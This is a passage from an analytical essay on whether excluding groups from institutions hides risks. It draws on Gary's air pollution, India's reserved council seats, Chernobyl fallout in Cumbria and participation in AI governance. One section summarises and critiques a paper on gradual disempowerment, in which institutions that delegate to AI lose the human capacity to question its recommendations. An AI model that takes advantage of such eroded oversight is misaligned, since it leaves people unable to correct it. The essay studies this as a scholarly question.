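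Gary is also better evidence for the claim about stages than for the claim about exclusion. Its residents could vote, and the silence affected the whole city. Crenson compared cities, whereas the exclusion argument compares groups of people. Poorer and Black residents of Gary did not bear the same burdens as everyone else, and *Environmental Inequalities*, Hurley's history of the city, examines the unequal distribution of pollution. But to show that exclusion kept these residents' concerns off the agenda, a study would have to trace who raised which concerns and what happened to them. If Crenson is right, Gary does show that people can have formal rights and still not get a serious risk discussed.

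### When silence means indifference

Perhaps nobody raised the issue because nobody cared much about it. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many others that didn't happen, and asked how a researcher could choose the ones that mattered. If residents wanted something and pursued it, a researcher using the New Haven method would probably notice. If they didn't, an outsider who called it a suppressed issue would be substituting his own priorities for theirs. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts people will demand clean air and they don't, the cause might be power or the theory might be wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

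Lukes first replies that power can exist even when it is hard to detect. That is true, but it gives no reason to think that power was at work in a given case. His more useful reply is that a researcher has to show both that people would have acted differently without the power in question and how that power stopped them. He thinks Crenson did both, because people generally don't want to breathe poisonous air, similar people in East Chicago acted much sooner, and US Steel's reputation explains the delay in Gary.

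Lukes adds the condition that cleaner air must not mean unemployment. People in a one-company town might reasonably have feared that it would, and Weigand's remark about companies that hinted at leaving suggests that the fear had some basis in that region. A steelworker who thinks the smoke is bad for him but would rather keep his job has noticed the risk and cares about it. Pluralists such as Polsby could say that he made a choice, while Lukes could say that the company set the terms. Their disagreement matters less to the exclusion argument than it seems, because in either case the city's records would be missing a risk that the steelworker knew about.

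Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the word "nondecision" covers both issues that somebody covertly killed and issues that disappeared because of a general bias in the system. The two call for different evidence and probably different remedies. Catching a mayor who buries reports might solve the first problem, but it won't help if the complaint form has no box for the hazard.

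Lukes suggests testing whether people's silence reflects real agreement by looking at what they do when the pressure on them eases. His examples include Czechs in 1968, when the government loosened its control, and Indian castes. Low castes often took up the customs of higher ones when they could, and at various times Untouchables converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered a way out of caste discrimination. This suggests that people at the bottom did not simply accept their position, though from outside it could look as if they did. Lukes admits that such evidence can never be conclusive. Converts may differ from those who stayed, and a government usually loosens its control when much else is changing.

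### Reserved seats in India

A 1993 amendment to India's constitution gave researchers a much cleaner test. It reserved a third of village council seats, and a third of council head positions, for women. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) studied 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan, where officials had effectively chosen at random which councils had to have a woman as head. The reserved and unreserved councils should therefore have been alike on average before the policy, so later differences are probably due to it. If women's concerns were already getting a fair hearing, or were the same as men's, the reservation should have changed little.

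Chattopadhyay and Duflo first looked at what villagers asked their councils for. Women in both states raised drinking water more often than men did. In West Bengal, women also complained more about roads, whereas in Rajasthan men did. Spending in reserved councils moved in the direction of the women's requests:

| | Council head reserved for a woman | Not reserved |
|---|---|---|
| West Bengal: drinking-water facilities built or repaired per village | About 24 | About 15 |
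| Rajasthan: drinking-water facilities built or repaired per village | About 7 | About 5 |
| Condition of roads in West Bengal | Better | Worse |
| Condition of roads in Rajasthan | Worse | Better |

The results for roads are the most persuasive evidence, because roads improved in the state where women wanted them and got worse in the state where men did. If women leaders had simply been more energetic, roads should have improved in both. So having a woman in charge affected what the council decided. In West Bengal, women were also about twice as likely to take a complaint to a reserved council, though Rajasthan showed little difference.

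Women were asking for water before the reservations, so the shortage of wells was a known need rather than an unrecognised risk. The study therefore mainly supports the argument that exclusion affects which needs are acted on, rather than which are recognised. It also supports the claim that others don't fully represent people who are excluded, since male heads heard the same requests and gave them less weight.

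*The Power of Political Voice* (Iyer, Mani, Mishra and Topalova, 2012) comes closer to measuring risk recognition. Indian states first held elections with seats reserved for women in different years, and the paper uses this timing to compare recorded crime before and after. Recorded crimes against women rose by about 46%, while crimes against men and crimes that don't target either sex did not rise.

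Such an increase could mean that men attacked women more often, perhaps in a backlash against the new councillors, or that more women reported attacks and more police officers recorded them. Iyer and her co-authors looked at murders to distinguish between the two explanations, because police record murders whether or not the victim's community feels able to complain. Murders of women did not increase significantly. Survey evidence also suggested that the police responded better where women led the council. The researchers concluded that the rise came mainly from reporting, and called it good news.

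This is the best available evidence that the risks people face are more likely to go unreported when those people have no part in decisions. Before the reservations, an official who read the crime figures would have underestimated the problem women faced. The figures don't measure how much still went unreported afterwards, and the timing of a state's elections is weaker evidence than random assignment, because states that held them early could have differed in other ways. The murder rate is also an incomplete check, because a backlash of beatings and harassment might leave it unchanged.

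Large numbers of women on local councils had more effect on recorded crime than women in higher-level leadership posts. This may be because a village woman finds it easier to approach a councillor who lives nearby than an official in the district capital. If so, a few representatives at the top of an institution would do much less to help it recognise risks than many people spread through it.

India's reservations gave women, half the adult population, a third of the seats on bodies whose members they could meet. Tenants or data workers on an AI company's advisory panel would have far less than that, so the effect may not be as large.

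### Policy myopia

One recent paper applies the idea of a failing agenda directly to AI. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines institutions that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible risks. Sahoo argues that it would become the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment, through three steps that reinforce one another:

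1. AI systems that compete for attention amplify whatever provokes the most outrage, and institutions move money toward it.
2. Staff who work on prevention leave or get reassigned to emergencies, until the institution no longer has people who could question the AI's recommendations.
3. The AI goes on applying the values that people gave it at the start, even after people's own values have changed.

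The first step has some support from research that predates AI, since Crenson found that concern about business development crowded out the issue of dirty air. The second step resembles the housing office case, where the caseworkers who left were the ones who could have spotted a problem. Sahoo connects a narrowing agenda to the loss of human control more directly than any of the earlier writers on gradual disempowerment. But he doesn't discuss which groups institutions exclude, or cite Schattschneider, Bachrach and Baratz, or Lukes.

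Sahoo models the second step, defining human capacity as an institution's ability to question and change what the AI recommends. Each year, capacity shrinks by 8% multiplied by the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, and by another 9% if people aren't using that capacity. An institution that delegates every decision and doesn't use its capacity keeps 83% of it each year. Sahoo reports that capacity falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as a register in which people can contest decisions, only delay this.

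However, the equation makes decline inevitable because it has no term for hiring, training or practice. Capacity can fall or stay the same but never rise, and any steady amount of delegation drives it toward zero. Sahoo finds an irreversible loss with each of three sets of rates and treats this as a sign that the result is robust, but any positive rates would produce that loss, and changing them affects only when it happens.

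A modest amount of training changes the result. Suppose it restores 5% of the institution's original capacity each year. If the institution delegates everything and leaves its staff idle, capacity settles at about 29% of the original level instead of disappearing. If it delegates half its decisions and its staff keep making the rest, it loses at most 4% a year, which the training more than replaces. But Sahoo assumes that institutions won't pay for training, because prevention has to compete with emergencies and with cheaper AI.

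The date also depends on a point of no return that the paper doesn't specify. At the fastest rate in Sahoo's baseline, capacity falls to half in about four years, a tenth in about twelve and a hundredth in about twenty-five, but the model gives no basis for judging which of these losses an institution could still recover from. The paper also doesn't specify the function that relates outrage and lost capacity to further delegation, and it treats the amount of outrage as an external input. Sahoo faults other proposals for doing the same, though he lists it among his own model's limitations.

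The evidence for the rates is poor. Sahoo cites a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the claim that complex mental skills fade by 10% to 20% a month without practice. For losses when people change roles in an organisation, he cites a paper about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. As a historical test, he says US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. These percentages can't be right, because federal spending in 2007 was more than $2.7 trillion. They may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the fall is real, nearly all of it happened without advanced AI, so it could show at most that emergencies crowd out prevention.

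Sahoo's warning about "legitimacy laundering" may be the most useful idea in the paper. An institution sets up a formal channel for objections, almost never upholds one, and cites the channel as a reason to delegate more. Baltimore's task forces did something similar without AI. A researcher could check for it by comparing how many objections people file with how many change a decision.

Sahoo also assumes that slow risks are hard to see, but months at the bottom of a housing queue are very visible to a family in an informal sublet. His account predicts that institutions would neglect such problems even if the people living with them had seats, because emergencies would take up everyone's attention. The exclusion argument predicts that at least some of these problems would come up sooner if those people had seats. Researchers could test this by comparing bodies that face similar emergencies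 but have different members, as India's village councils did.

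## Whether excluded groups see risks that others miss

The men who headed India's village councils already knew that women wanted wells, but gave the request less weight. The argument from exclusion also includes two claims about knowledge: that particular groups notice some risks first, and that other people don't raise those risks for them. Either claim could be false. A tenant and a housing inspector might notice the same damp wall on the same day. Or the tenant might notice it months earlier, but if the inspector reports it on his next visit, the city loses only a little time by not asking her.

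### Standpoint theory

Feminist philosophers supplied much of the theory behind the claim that excluded groups see risks that others miss, adapting Marxist ideas about what workers can see that owners can't. Wylie (2003) separates two theses in *Why Standpoint Matters*. The situated knowledge thesis is that people's social location systematically shapes and limits what they know. Social location means their place in a hierarchy of power, including their work, their living conditions and the concepts they have for describing their lives. The inversion thesis is that people whom a society dismisses as uninformed may know some things better than those above them.

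Wylie illustrates the inversion thesis with Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a murder mystery by Barbara Neely. Blanche's rich white employers talk in front of her as if she were not there, and she empties their rubbish and runs their errands. When something puzzles her, she asks an older woman who hears a lot from other domestic workers. Blanche's living depends on reading her employers' motives correctly, and she gains nothing by believing the family's account of itself. So she has better evidence than the police and fewer reasons to ignore it. Blanche is fictional, so the example shows how the advantage could arise, not how often it does.

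Wylie rejects both the idea that a group has a fixed essence and the idea that its members are automatically better informed, although standpoint theorists are often accused of thinking that all women, or all oppressed people, know better by nature. She distinguishes a location, which people just have, from a standpoint, which they achieve by working out how power affects what they and others know. In the housing office, one caseworker might notice an odd refusal. The caseworkers would have something closer to a standpoint if they compared notes, found that nearly all the odd refusals were to families in sublets, and asked why nobody above them had noticed.

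Wylie also acknowledges that people at the bottom may lack relevant knowledge, since oppression often deprives them of education and information. Workers in a factory on Mexico's northern border know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of them, but may know little about the movements of capital that brought the factory from West Virginia and could take it to Indonesia. They would be good at spotting a dangerous production line, but could easily miss the risk that the plant will close.

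Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explains why ordinary scientific method might not make up for missing groups. Having different teams repeat an experiment tends to reveal a bias peculiar to one team, but it will not expose an assumption that every team shares. Harding's remedy, "strong objectivity", is to examine the researchers' own social position as critically as the thing they study, and to begin research from the lives of marginalised people. She argues that those lives supply the questions, though the answers may lie elsewhere, for example in the habits of policymakers.

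Harding adds that anyone can begin from those lives. Hegel was not a slave, yet he saw the relation between master and slave from the slave's side, and Marx based his theory of class on factory labour that he did not do himself. This is a problem for the claim that other people won't raise the risks an excluded group faces. If a careful outsider can start from tenants' lives, a city could hire a good researcher instead of giving tenants seats. Standpoint theory gives reasons to expect that outsiders often won't make the effort, but finding out how often requires evidence about how people behave, which philosophy doesn't provide.

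### Why a warning might not be passed on

The philosopher Helen Longino gives a reason to include more people that doesn't depend on anyone having special insight. She argues that scientists always rely on background assumptions to connect evidence to a theory, and that they struggle to see the assumptions they share. In her view, science becomes objective through criticism, so a research community must have public places for criticism and shared standards for judging it, must change its views in response to it, and must not let social or political power decide whose arguments count.

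On this view, a city that excludes tenants loses critics, even if tenants are no better than anyone else at observing. But under Longino's shared standards, the community doesn't have to accept every objection. If a tenant blamed damp on a curse, the community would hear the claim but probably reject it.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways a good warning can fail. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack a shared concept for a harm because those who suffer it have had little part in forming common concepts. Fricker's main example of the second is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not find words for what had happened and gave "personal" reasons,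 and officials turned her down. She later met women at a seminar who had similar stories, and the group named what had happened to them "sexual harassment".

An unprejudiced official could still have rejected Wood's claim, so training officials to be fairer would not have been enough. Her case also supports the view that other people won't raise a group's risks on its behalf. Plenty of people at Cornell could have seen the professor's behaviour, but they had no word that marked it as a kind of harm rather than one man's bad manners.

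A warning can also fail because nobody funds the research needed to check it. Sociologists, including David Hess and Scott Frickel, use the term "undone science" for research that affected groups or social movements want but that nobody funds or completes. It differs from ordinary ignorance because somebody has already identified the gap. The gap can also sustain itself. Residents may ask for a study of a chemical, and the agency may reply that there is no evidence of harm, when there is no evidence because nobody has done the study. But not every study that a campaign group wants is worth its cost, so a list of undone science is not necessarily a list of hidden dangers.

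### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The best-known case of experts ignoring local knowledge began in May 1986, when thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto British hills. Nisbet (2026) gives the chronology in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. On 13 May, officials found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

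In July the government extended the three-week ban indefinitely. Three weeks had seemed long enough because lambs excrete half their caesium about every twelve days, so a lamb at 1,500 that took in no more would drop below the limit in about a week. Across the UK, the restrictions at first covered more than four million sheep, and the last ended in 2012.

The scientists had studied caesium in lowland clay soils, which lock it away from plant roots. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which it stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed Cumbrian farmers about the crisis. According to Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the farmers corrected the experts on at least two practical points:

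- Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. The farmers knew that there was very little of it, and one said it would "be reduced to a desert in days".
- Scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiments for that reason.

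Events could have proved the farmers wrong in both cases, but did not. However, the mistake that prolonged the crisis most was about the chemistry of caesium in peat, which farmers would not learn from keeping sheep. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had understood the problem and warned the government, but that its advisers thought more like physicists and ignored them. The ecologists said this after the event, and Wynne calls the question of who knew what extremely complex. If they were right, the most important knowledge that was excluded came from other scientists, not from the people who were harmed.

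The farmers also suspected that much of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactive material over much the same hills. Scientists said they could rule this out. Caesium comes in two radioactive forms, and one decays much faster than the other, so the ratio between them shows how old a deposit is. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

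The farmers were partly right about Sellafield, but largely for reasons that would not have convinced a chemist. They pointed to the secrecy surrounding the fire and to a map on which the worst contamination formed a crescent beside the plant. Their distrust led them to ask how much caesium had been on the fells before Chernobyl, which was a good question. The ministry sent them a document with only later measurements, and then earlier figures for the coast. Nisbet confirms that nobody had measured the nearby uplands. This is a clear example of undone science, although the missing data don't prove the farmers' further suspicion that the government had deliberately avoided looking.

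In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans draw a different lesson from the same events. They separate expertise from political rights. In their view, the scientists should have listened to the farmers because the farmers were experts without certificates. This would give a shepherd a say in the fencing experiment but not a shopkeeper from the same valley, though they were equally shut out and both had to live with the fallout.

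Some outsiders came to understand what the farmers knew. Nisbet describes scientists from a local research institute whom the farmers trusted. They lived in the area, stayed on farms for days at a time and were open about what they didn't know. In 1997, other researchers consulted farmers and their unions about alternatives to the restrictions and dropped many of those alternatives as impractical. Outsiders can therefore learn to raise a group's concerns, but in this case it took a good deal of time on farms, and the formal consultation came a decade too late to help with the worst of the crisis.

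### Patents on women's health

The Cumbrian case is a single episode, and people tend to remember episodes in which the experts were wrong. *Who do we invent for?* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2021) provides more systematic evidence, using software to classify the subjects of more than 440,000 American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, and majority-female teams were 18% more likely, as AAAS's *While women inventors focus more on women's health* reports.

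The 35% rise is relative to a low base. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2019), in *Female Inventors and Inventions*, an earlier version of the research, put the share of patents with a female focus at roughly 9.5% to 13.5% over the period. If 10% of men's patents concerned women's health, a share 35% higher would be 13.5% of women's patents. Most women were inventing something else, and men produced most of the inventions for women because far more inventors were men.

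In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning estimates that if men and women had been equally represented among inventors, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%. This implies an actual total of about 54,000, roughly nine-tenths of what an equal profession would have produced. By this measure, other people did supply most of what the missing women would have contributed. The estimate assumes that women who never became inventors would have chosen subjects much as existing women inventors did. It also counts a minor device and a major treatment equally, so the missing tenth could matter more or less than its size suggests.

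Employers may also have steered women into fields such as gynaecology. That can't fully explain the pattern, which also appears within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. IESE Business School's *Patently underrepresented* (2021) quotes the researchers' conclusion that women both work more often in female-focused fields and spot more opportunities to invent for women in other fields.

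*Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020) reports that areas of research with a higher share of female inventors produced more inventions for women only when women led the teams. More women in supporting roles had no such effect. This is evidence against the idea that an institution can recognise more risks by inviting people to meetings without giving them a say in what it works on. But it also suggests that the junior women may have noticed the same problems as the women who led teams, and lacked the power to pursue them. Patents record what inventors chose to work on, which is only indirect evidence of what they noticed.

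### Diverse problem-solvers

A well-known mathematical argument for diversity doesn't rely on any group's experience. Hong and Page (2004) made it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, where they modelled a problem as a ring of positions, each with a score. A solver has a few fixed step sizes, such as two, five and nine places. She checks the positions those steps reach, moves whenever one has a higher score, and stops when none does. In a team, the next member carries on from where the last one got stuck.

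When Hong and Page drew teams from a large pool of capable solvers, a team picked at random did better than a team of the best individuals. The best individuals tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. A random team contained weaker solvers, but when one member got stuck, another could often make progress.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem under fairly demanding conditions. No solver can always find the best position alone, somebody in the pool must be able to improve on any position short of the best, and the pool and the teams must be large. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls the paper's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and objects that these conditions come close to assuming the conclusion. A big enough random team will include every kind of solver, so it can't get stuck short of the best position, while a team of top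 performers from a huge pool will consist of copies of the single best solver, who sometimes does.

A later paper, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and reached the milder conclusion that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show whether or when it does.

Even if the result were secure, it would apply to differences in method rather than demographic differences. The University of Michigan's announcement of the finding, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, defined diversity as differences in how people represent and approach a problem, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience. In Cumbria, a panel of men and women from six countries would probably have made the same mistake if they had all studied caesium in clay. Two men from the same village would have done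 better if one had been an ecologist who knew peat and the other a sheep farmer.

Demographic differences matter when they reflect differences in relevant experience, as sex does with endometriosis or menopause. Koning and colleagues likewise expect the diversity of inventors to matter more where an invention affects groups differently. An institution that wants to find the risks of a housing model should identify the people who live or work with the model's decisions. Recruiting a more varied set of graduates from the same two universities might not help much.

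The model also leaves out the problem that Fricker describes, because it assumes that every solver on the ring recognises a better position as soon as a colleague finds it. The Cumbrian scientists had received the farmers' warning about fences but went ahead anyway.

### Knowledge or values

Groups may also disagree about risks because they have different values, without either side knowing more. In 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans. White men rated a long list of hazards as less risky than white women and people of colour did, a pattern researchers now call the white male effect. Much of the gap came from about 30% of the white men, who gave very low ratings. These men tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and to trust institutions more.

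White men may see less risk because they face less. In 2007, Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues proposed another explanation, after surveying about 1,800 Americans about their values and fears. They found that white men's lower concern about environmental risks came mainly from those who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom over equality and collective action. They proposed that people resist the idea that an activity is dangerous if their standing among people like themselves depends on that activity, and called this identity-protective cognition. For example, a man whose friends respect him for running a chemical plant risks losing that respect if he decides that chemical plants are dangerous.

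If Kahan is right, a woman who fears nuclear waste more than her brother does may have no knowledge that he lacks. Adding her to a committee would lengthen its list of risks without necessarily making it more accurate. But his account also implies that the people in charge have a motive to play down certain risks. A board made up entirely of men with that motive would overlook the same risks, and no member would have a reason to correct the others. Mixing people with different motives might help, although opposite biases would not necessarily cancel out.

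Identity clearly shaped the farmers' suspicions in Cumbria. Some suspected that scientists had known all along how long the contamination would last, while others thought the scientists were arrogant and ignorant. Wynne points out that these theories contradict each other, and argues that both were ways of defending the farmers' identity as specialists. Farmers in the same position also didn't always have the same fears. Nisbet reports that some younger farmers, who had grown up with the restrictions, were calmer about the risk. Yet the farmers' defensive suspicion of Sellafield turned out to be partly correct, so the motive behind a warning is a poor guide to its accuracy.

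Checking whether people's warnings were correct can sometimes separate knowledge from values, which surveys of how worried they are can't do. Suppose the city's housing model has ten serious faults. Staff list twelve suspected faults, six of which prove serious. The city then consults an outside panel, which adds eight more suspected faults. The table compares a panel that knows something the staff don't with one that is merely more worried.

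| | Suspected faults listed | Serious faults found | Share of serious faults found | Share of list that is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 12 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| With a well-informed panel | 20 | 9 | 90% | 45% |
| With a merely worried panel | 20 | 6 | 60% | 30% |

Both panels produce a list of twenty, so the length of the list doesn't show which panel was worth consulting. The well-informed panel also slightly lowers the share of items on the list that are real. Whether that matters depends on costs. If it costs £2,000 to check an item and £50,000 to miss a serious fault, the city should check new suggestions as long as more than one in twenty-five is serious. Three in eight of the well-informed panel's new suggestions are serious, which is far above that threshold.

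These sums hold only if the city can check everything. If it can check only twelve items, eight false alarms could push real faults out of the queue, and the worried panel would do harm. The sums also depend on everyone agreeing about what counts as serious. Staff and tenants might agree that the model delays one family in fifty by a month, but disagree about whether that belongs on the list. Checking can't settle this disagreement, which is a reason to give tenants a say even if they know nothing that the staff don't.

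### Risks that nobody has lived through

Situated knowledge comes from experience, and nobody has experienced human extinction or a permanent loss of human influence over the world. The claim that affected groups notice risks first is therefore weakest for the largest risks. Gradual disempowerment is a counterexample, since researchers who specialise in AI risk named it before any excluded group did.

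An unfamiliar risk usually has parts that some people already know well. When radioactive fallout reached hill farms in 1986, the farmers could not have predicted how caesium would behave in peat, but they knew how long valley grass lasts, how sheep react to fences and how the authorities had behaved after the last accident. Similarly, a caseworker is no authority on whether AI will take over most of the economy, but she may well know whether the housing office's appeals still change any decisions. Such appeals are one of the things that would have to fail for gradual disempowerment to happen.

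Gradual disempowerment has more parts that excluded groups have already experienced than a sudden takeover does. Coal miners in Clear Fork Valley knew what it was like to complain to institutions that could safely ignore them. Dutch families falsely accused of fraud learned how hard it is to argue with an automated system that officials trust. People like them could probably recognise early losses of influence that a software engineer would miss. They would have no particular advantage in judging whether many such losses will add up to permanent disempowerment, just as the factory workers on the Mexican border could describe the production line better than the flow of capital.

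Experience can also mislead people about something new. A caseworker who has kept her job through five computer systems, each introduced with grand promises, has good reason to expect the same of the sixth. If the sixth can do her job, her experience will have made her slower to see the danger than a newcomer would be.

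## Who takes part in AI research and governance, and which risks are recorded

So far, the evidence that exclusion hides risks has come from village wells, steel towns and sheep farms. Several critics say the same thing is happening in AI, where a small group of fairly similar people decides which risks to study and regulate. They make three claims: some groups are absent from research and governance, those groups would have different beliefs about the risks, and their absence changes what governments and funders do. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a committee of men might worry about the same risks as a committee of women, and a widely known risk might still get no funding.

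### Who does the research

A few countries and companies build most of the leading AI models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models worldwide. Universities still publish a great deal of AI research, but *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have an advantage in setting the field's goals because they have far more computing power than even top universities.

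In *The Gender Trust Gap in AI*, George and Manalese (2025) cite estimates from other studies that women make up 18% of AI researchers worldwide and under a third of the AI workforce. Women hold 8% of chief executive posts at the top hundred technology companies. Such estimates depend on who counts as an AI researcher, so small differences between them don't mean much.

Figures for people who work on AI risk are scarcer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports them for 272 experts surveyed in late 2025. About 26% were women and 68% were men. Of the 211 whose region was known, 167 were from North America or Europe, 17 from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Among those whose employer was known, 45% worked for universities, 5% for governments, and 4%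 (nine people) for the companies that build the most advanced AI.

Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel through their own database, referrals, professional networks and a public form. Of the 826 people they invited from the database and referrals, 163 completed the survey. Researchers with other contacts might have found more Africans, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

To join the panel, experts also needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, think tank, government agency or university, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. A Kenyan content moderator who had spent five years reading the material that AI companies filter out would probably not have qualified. The panel judged AI users and people affected by AI decisions to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks it considered, but belonging to one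 of these groups was not enough to join.

### Who sits on governance bodies

The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an expert advisory body, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. In a press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, the UN warned that most people might have the effects of AI imposed on them "without their having any say".

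Draft slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, list the seven countries that took part in all seven initiatives as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the members of the G7, and no other country could have taken part in all seven because one was a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 countries that took part in none is more informative. It includes nine of the world's top sixty AI countries, which suggests that a country could have a substantial AI sector and still be left out. But the count omits a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two UN General Assembly resolutions, in which far more countries took part, so it measures absence from groups of mostly rich countries rather than from all international discussion of AI.

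The UN has since set up a scientific panel with a much broader membership. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality. They came from an open call that drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists other members from countries including Senegal, Uganda, Pakistan, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

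The UN General Assembly appointed the artificial intelligence panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, voted against it and called it a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. A group of developing countries regretted that the matter had gone to a vote and repeated its call for fair inclusion in AI governance.

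The panel can't set rules, and military AI is outside its mandate. Its main job is to summarise existing research, which limits how many risks a varied membership can add to the list. A member from Uganda may know of a danger that nobody has studied, but the panel will have little evidence to summarise. The panel was due to present its first report in Geneva in July 2026 at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN member states but can't regulate either. India hosted the 2026 meeting in the series of AI summits that Britain started in 2023.

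In September 2026, a much smaller group signed the White House accord on AI. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, the signatories were President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers the companies' internal controls and outside auditors, and is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The list of signatories doesn't show whom the companies or the White House consulted. But the six companies can change how they build AI, and Trump is the only elected signatory.

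Participation has therefore widened most in advisory bodies. The UN panel has members from every region but no authority over any company. The accord's signatories, who have a great deal of power over AI, all come from one country. Having authority as well as a seat seems to matter. Reserving seats for women on India's village councils changed what the councils built because those seats came with control over spending.

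### What the critics say was missed

In November 2023, Britain held a summit on the safety of the most advanced AI at Bletchley Park. Swali (2023), in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, objected that discussion had centred on catastrophes such as AI-designed weapons. The programme mentioned "global inequalities" but not gender. She listed risks that the summit could miss as a result:

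- Criminals could use AI to make sexual deepfakes and harass women and children.
- Biased software could recommend fewer women for jobs, withdraw people's benefits or refuse them marriage licences.
- Medical AI could work less well for women. In one study, models for predicting liver disease were more likely to miss it in women than in men.
- Biological weapons could affect the sexes differently, for example by damaging fertility.

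The last of these shows what a different set of participants might add, since it concerns a catastrophe already on the agenda. But Swali also pointed out that a British government paper on AI safety had acknowledged the problem of unbalanced data, so officials knew about at least some of the risks on her list. These risks appeared in a background paper but not on the programme.

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had made a related complaint that July in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*. They argued that the prevailing technical approach to safety could not deal with the dangers of AI, which also depend on the people and institutions around it. They noted that companies were investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

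Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI research routinely leaves out affected communities, other academic disciplines, and researchers who can't afford enough computing power, a problem they call "normalized exclusion". In their view, pursuing artificial general intelligence makes this worse, because people who expect one system to do every job feel less need for doctors, lawyers or data labellers to help design it. As a result, the field might miss the harm done by software that is supposed to predict crime or job performance but doesn't work.

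Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue mainly that exclusion narrows the field's goals and reduces innovation, which gives less direct support to the claim that it narrows which risks are recognised. One of their examples is image-recognition software that labels Black people as gorillas, which they say still happened more than eight years after people first identified the problem. Companies had known about the risk since 2015, so if the problem did persist, it was not because they had failed to notice it. The paper also cites Hong and Page's model of diverse problem-solvers, which is weak support for including particular communities.

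In *AI Governance*, a presentation for the Indian organisation IT for Change, Sanjay (2026) separates harms that are coming to light from harms that remain hidden. The first group includes deepfakes, biased hiring and wrongful exclusion from welfare. The hidden harms come mostly from making AI rather than using it. They include poor conditions for data labellers, environmental damage, the dispossession of communities, companies' capture of women's Indigenous knowledge for their datasets, and the lack of a political voice for those affected.

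Swali said the summit could miss several harms that Sanjay, less than three years later, described as increasingly visible. They are only two authors, writing for different audiences, so this is weak evidence of a trend. But it fits the view that concerns left off the agenda can be added fairly quickly once people campaign about them.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that human rights violations could lead to societal collapse. Violations could weaken democracy, a weakened democracy could fail to coordinate, and a society that can't coordinate might be unable to deal with a threat to its existence. They consider this route about as plausible as collapse caused by AI with the wrong goals, but think it gets far less attention because it is harder to model. They don't dismiss long-term risks, and this one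 has a good deal in common with gradual disempowerment.

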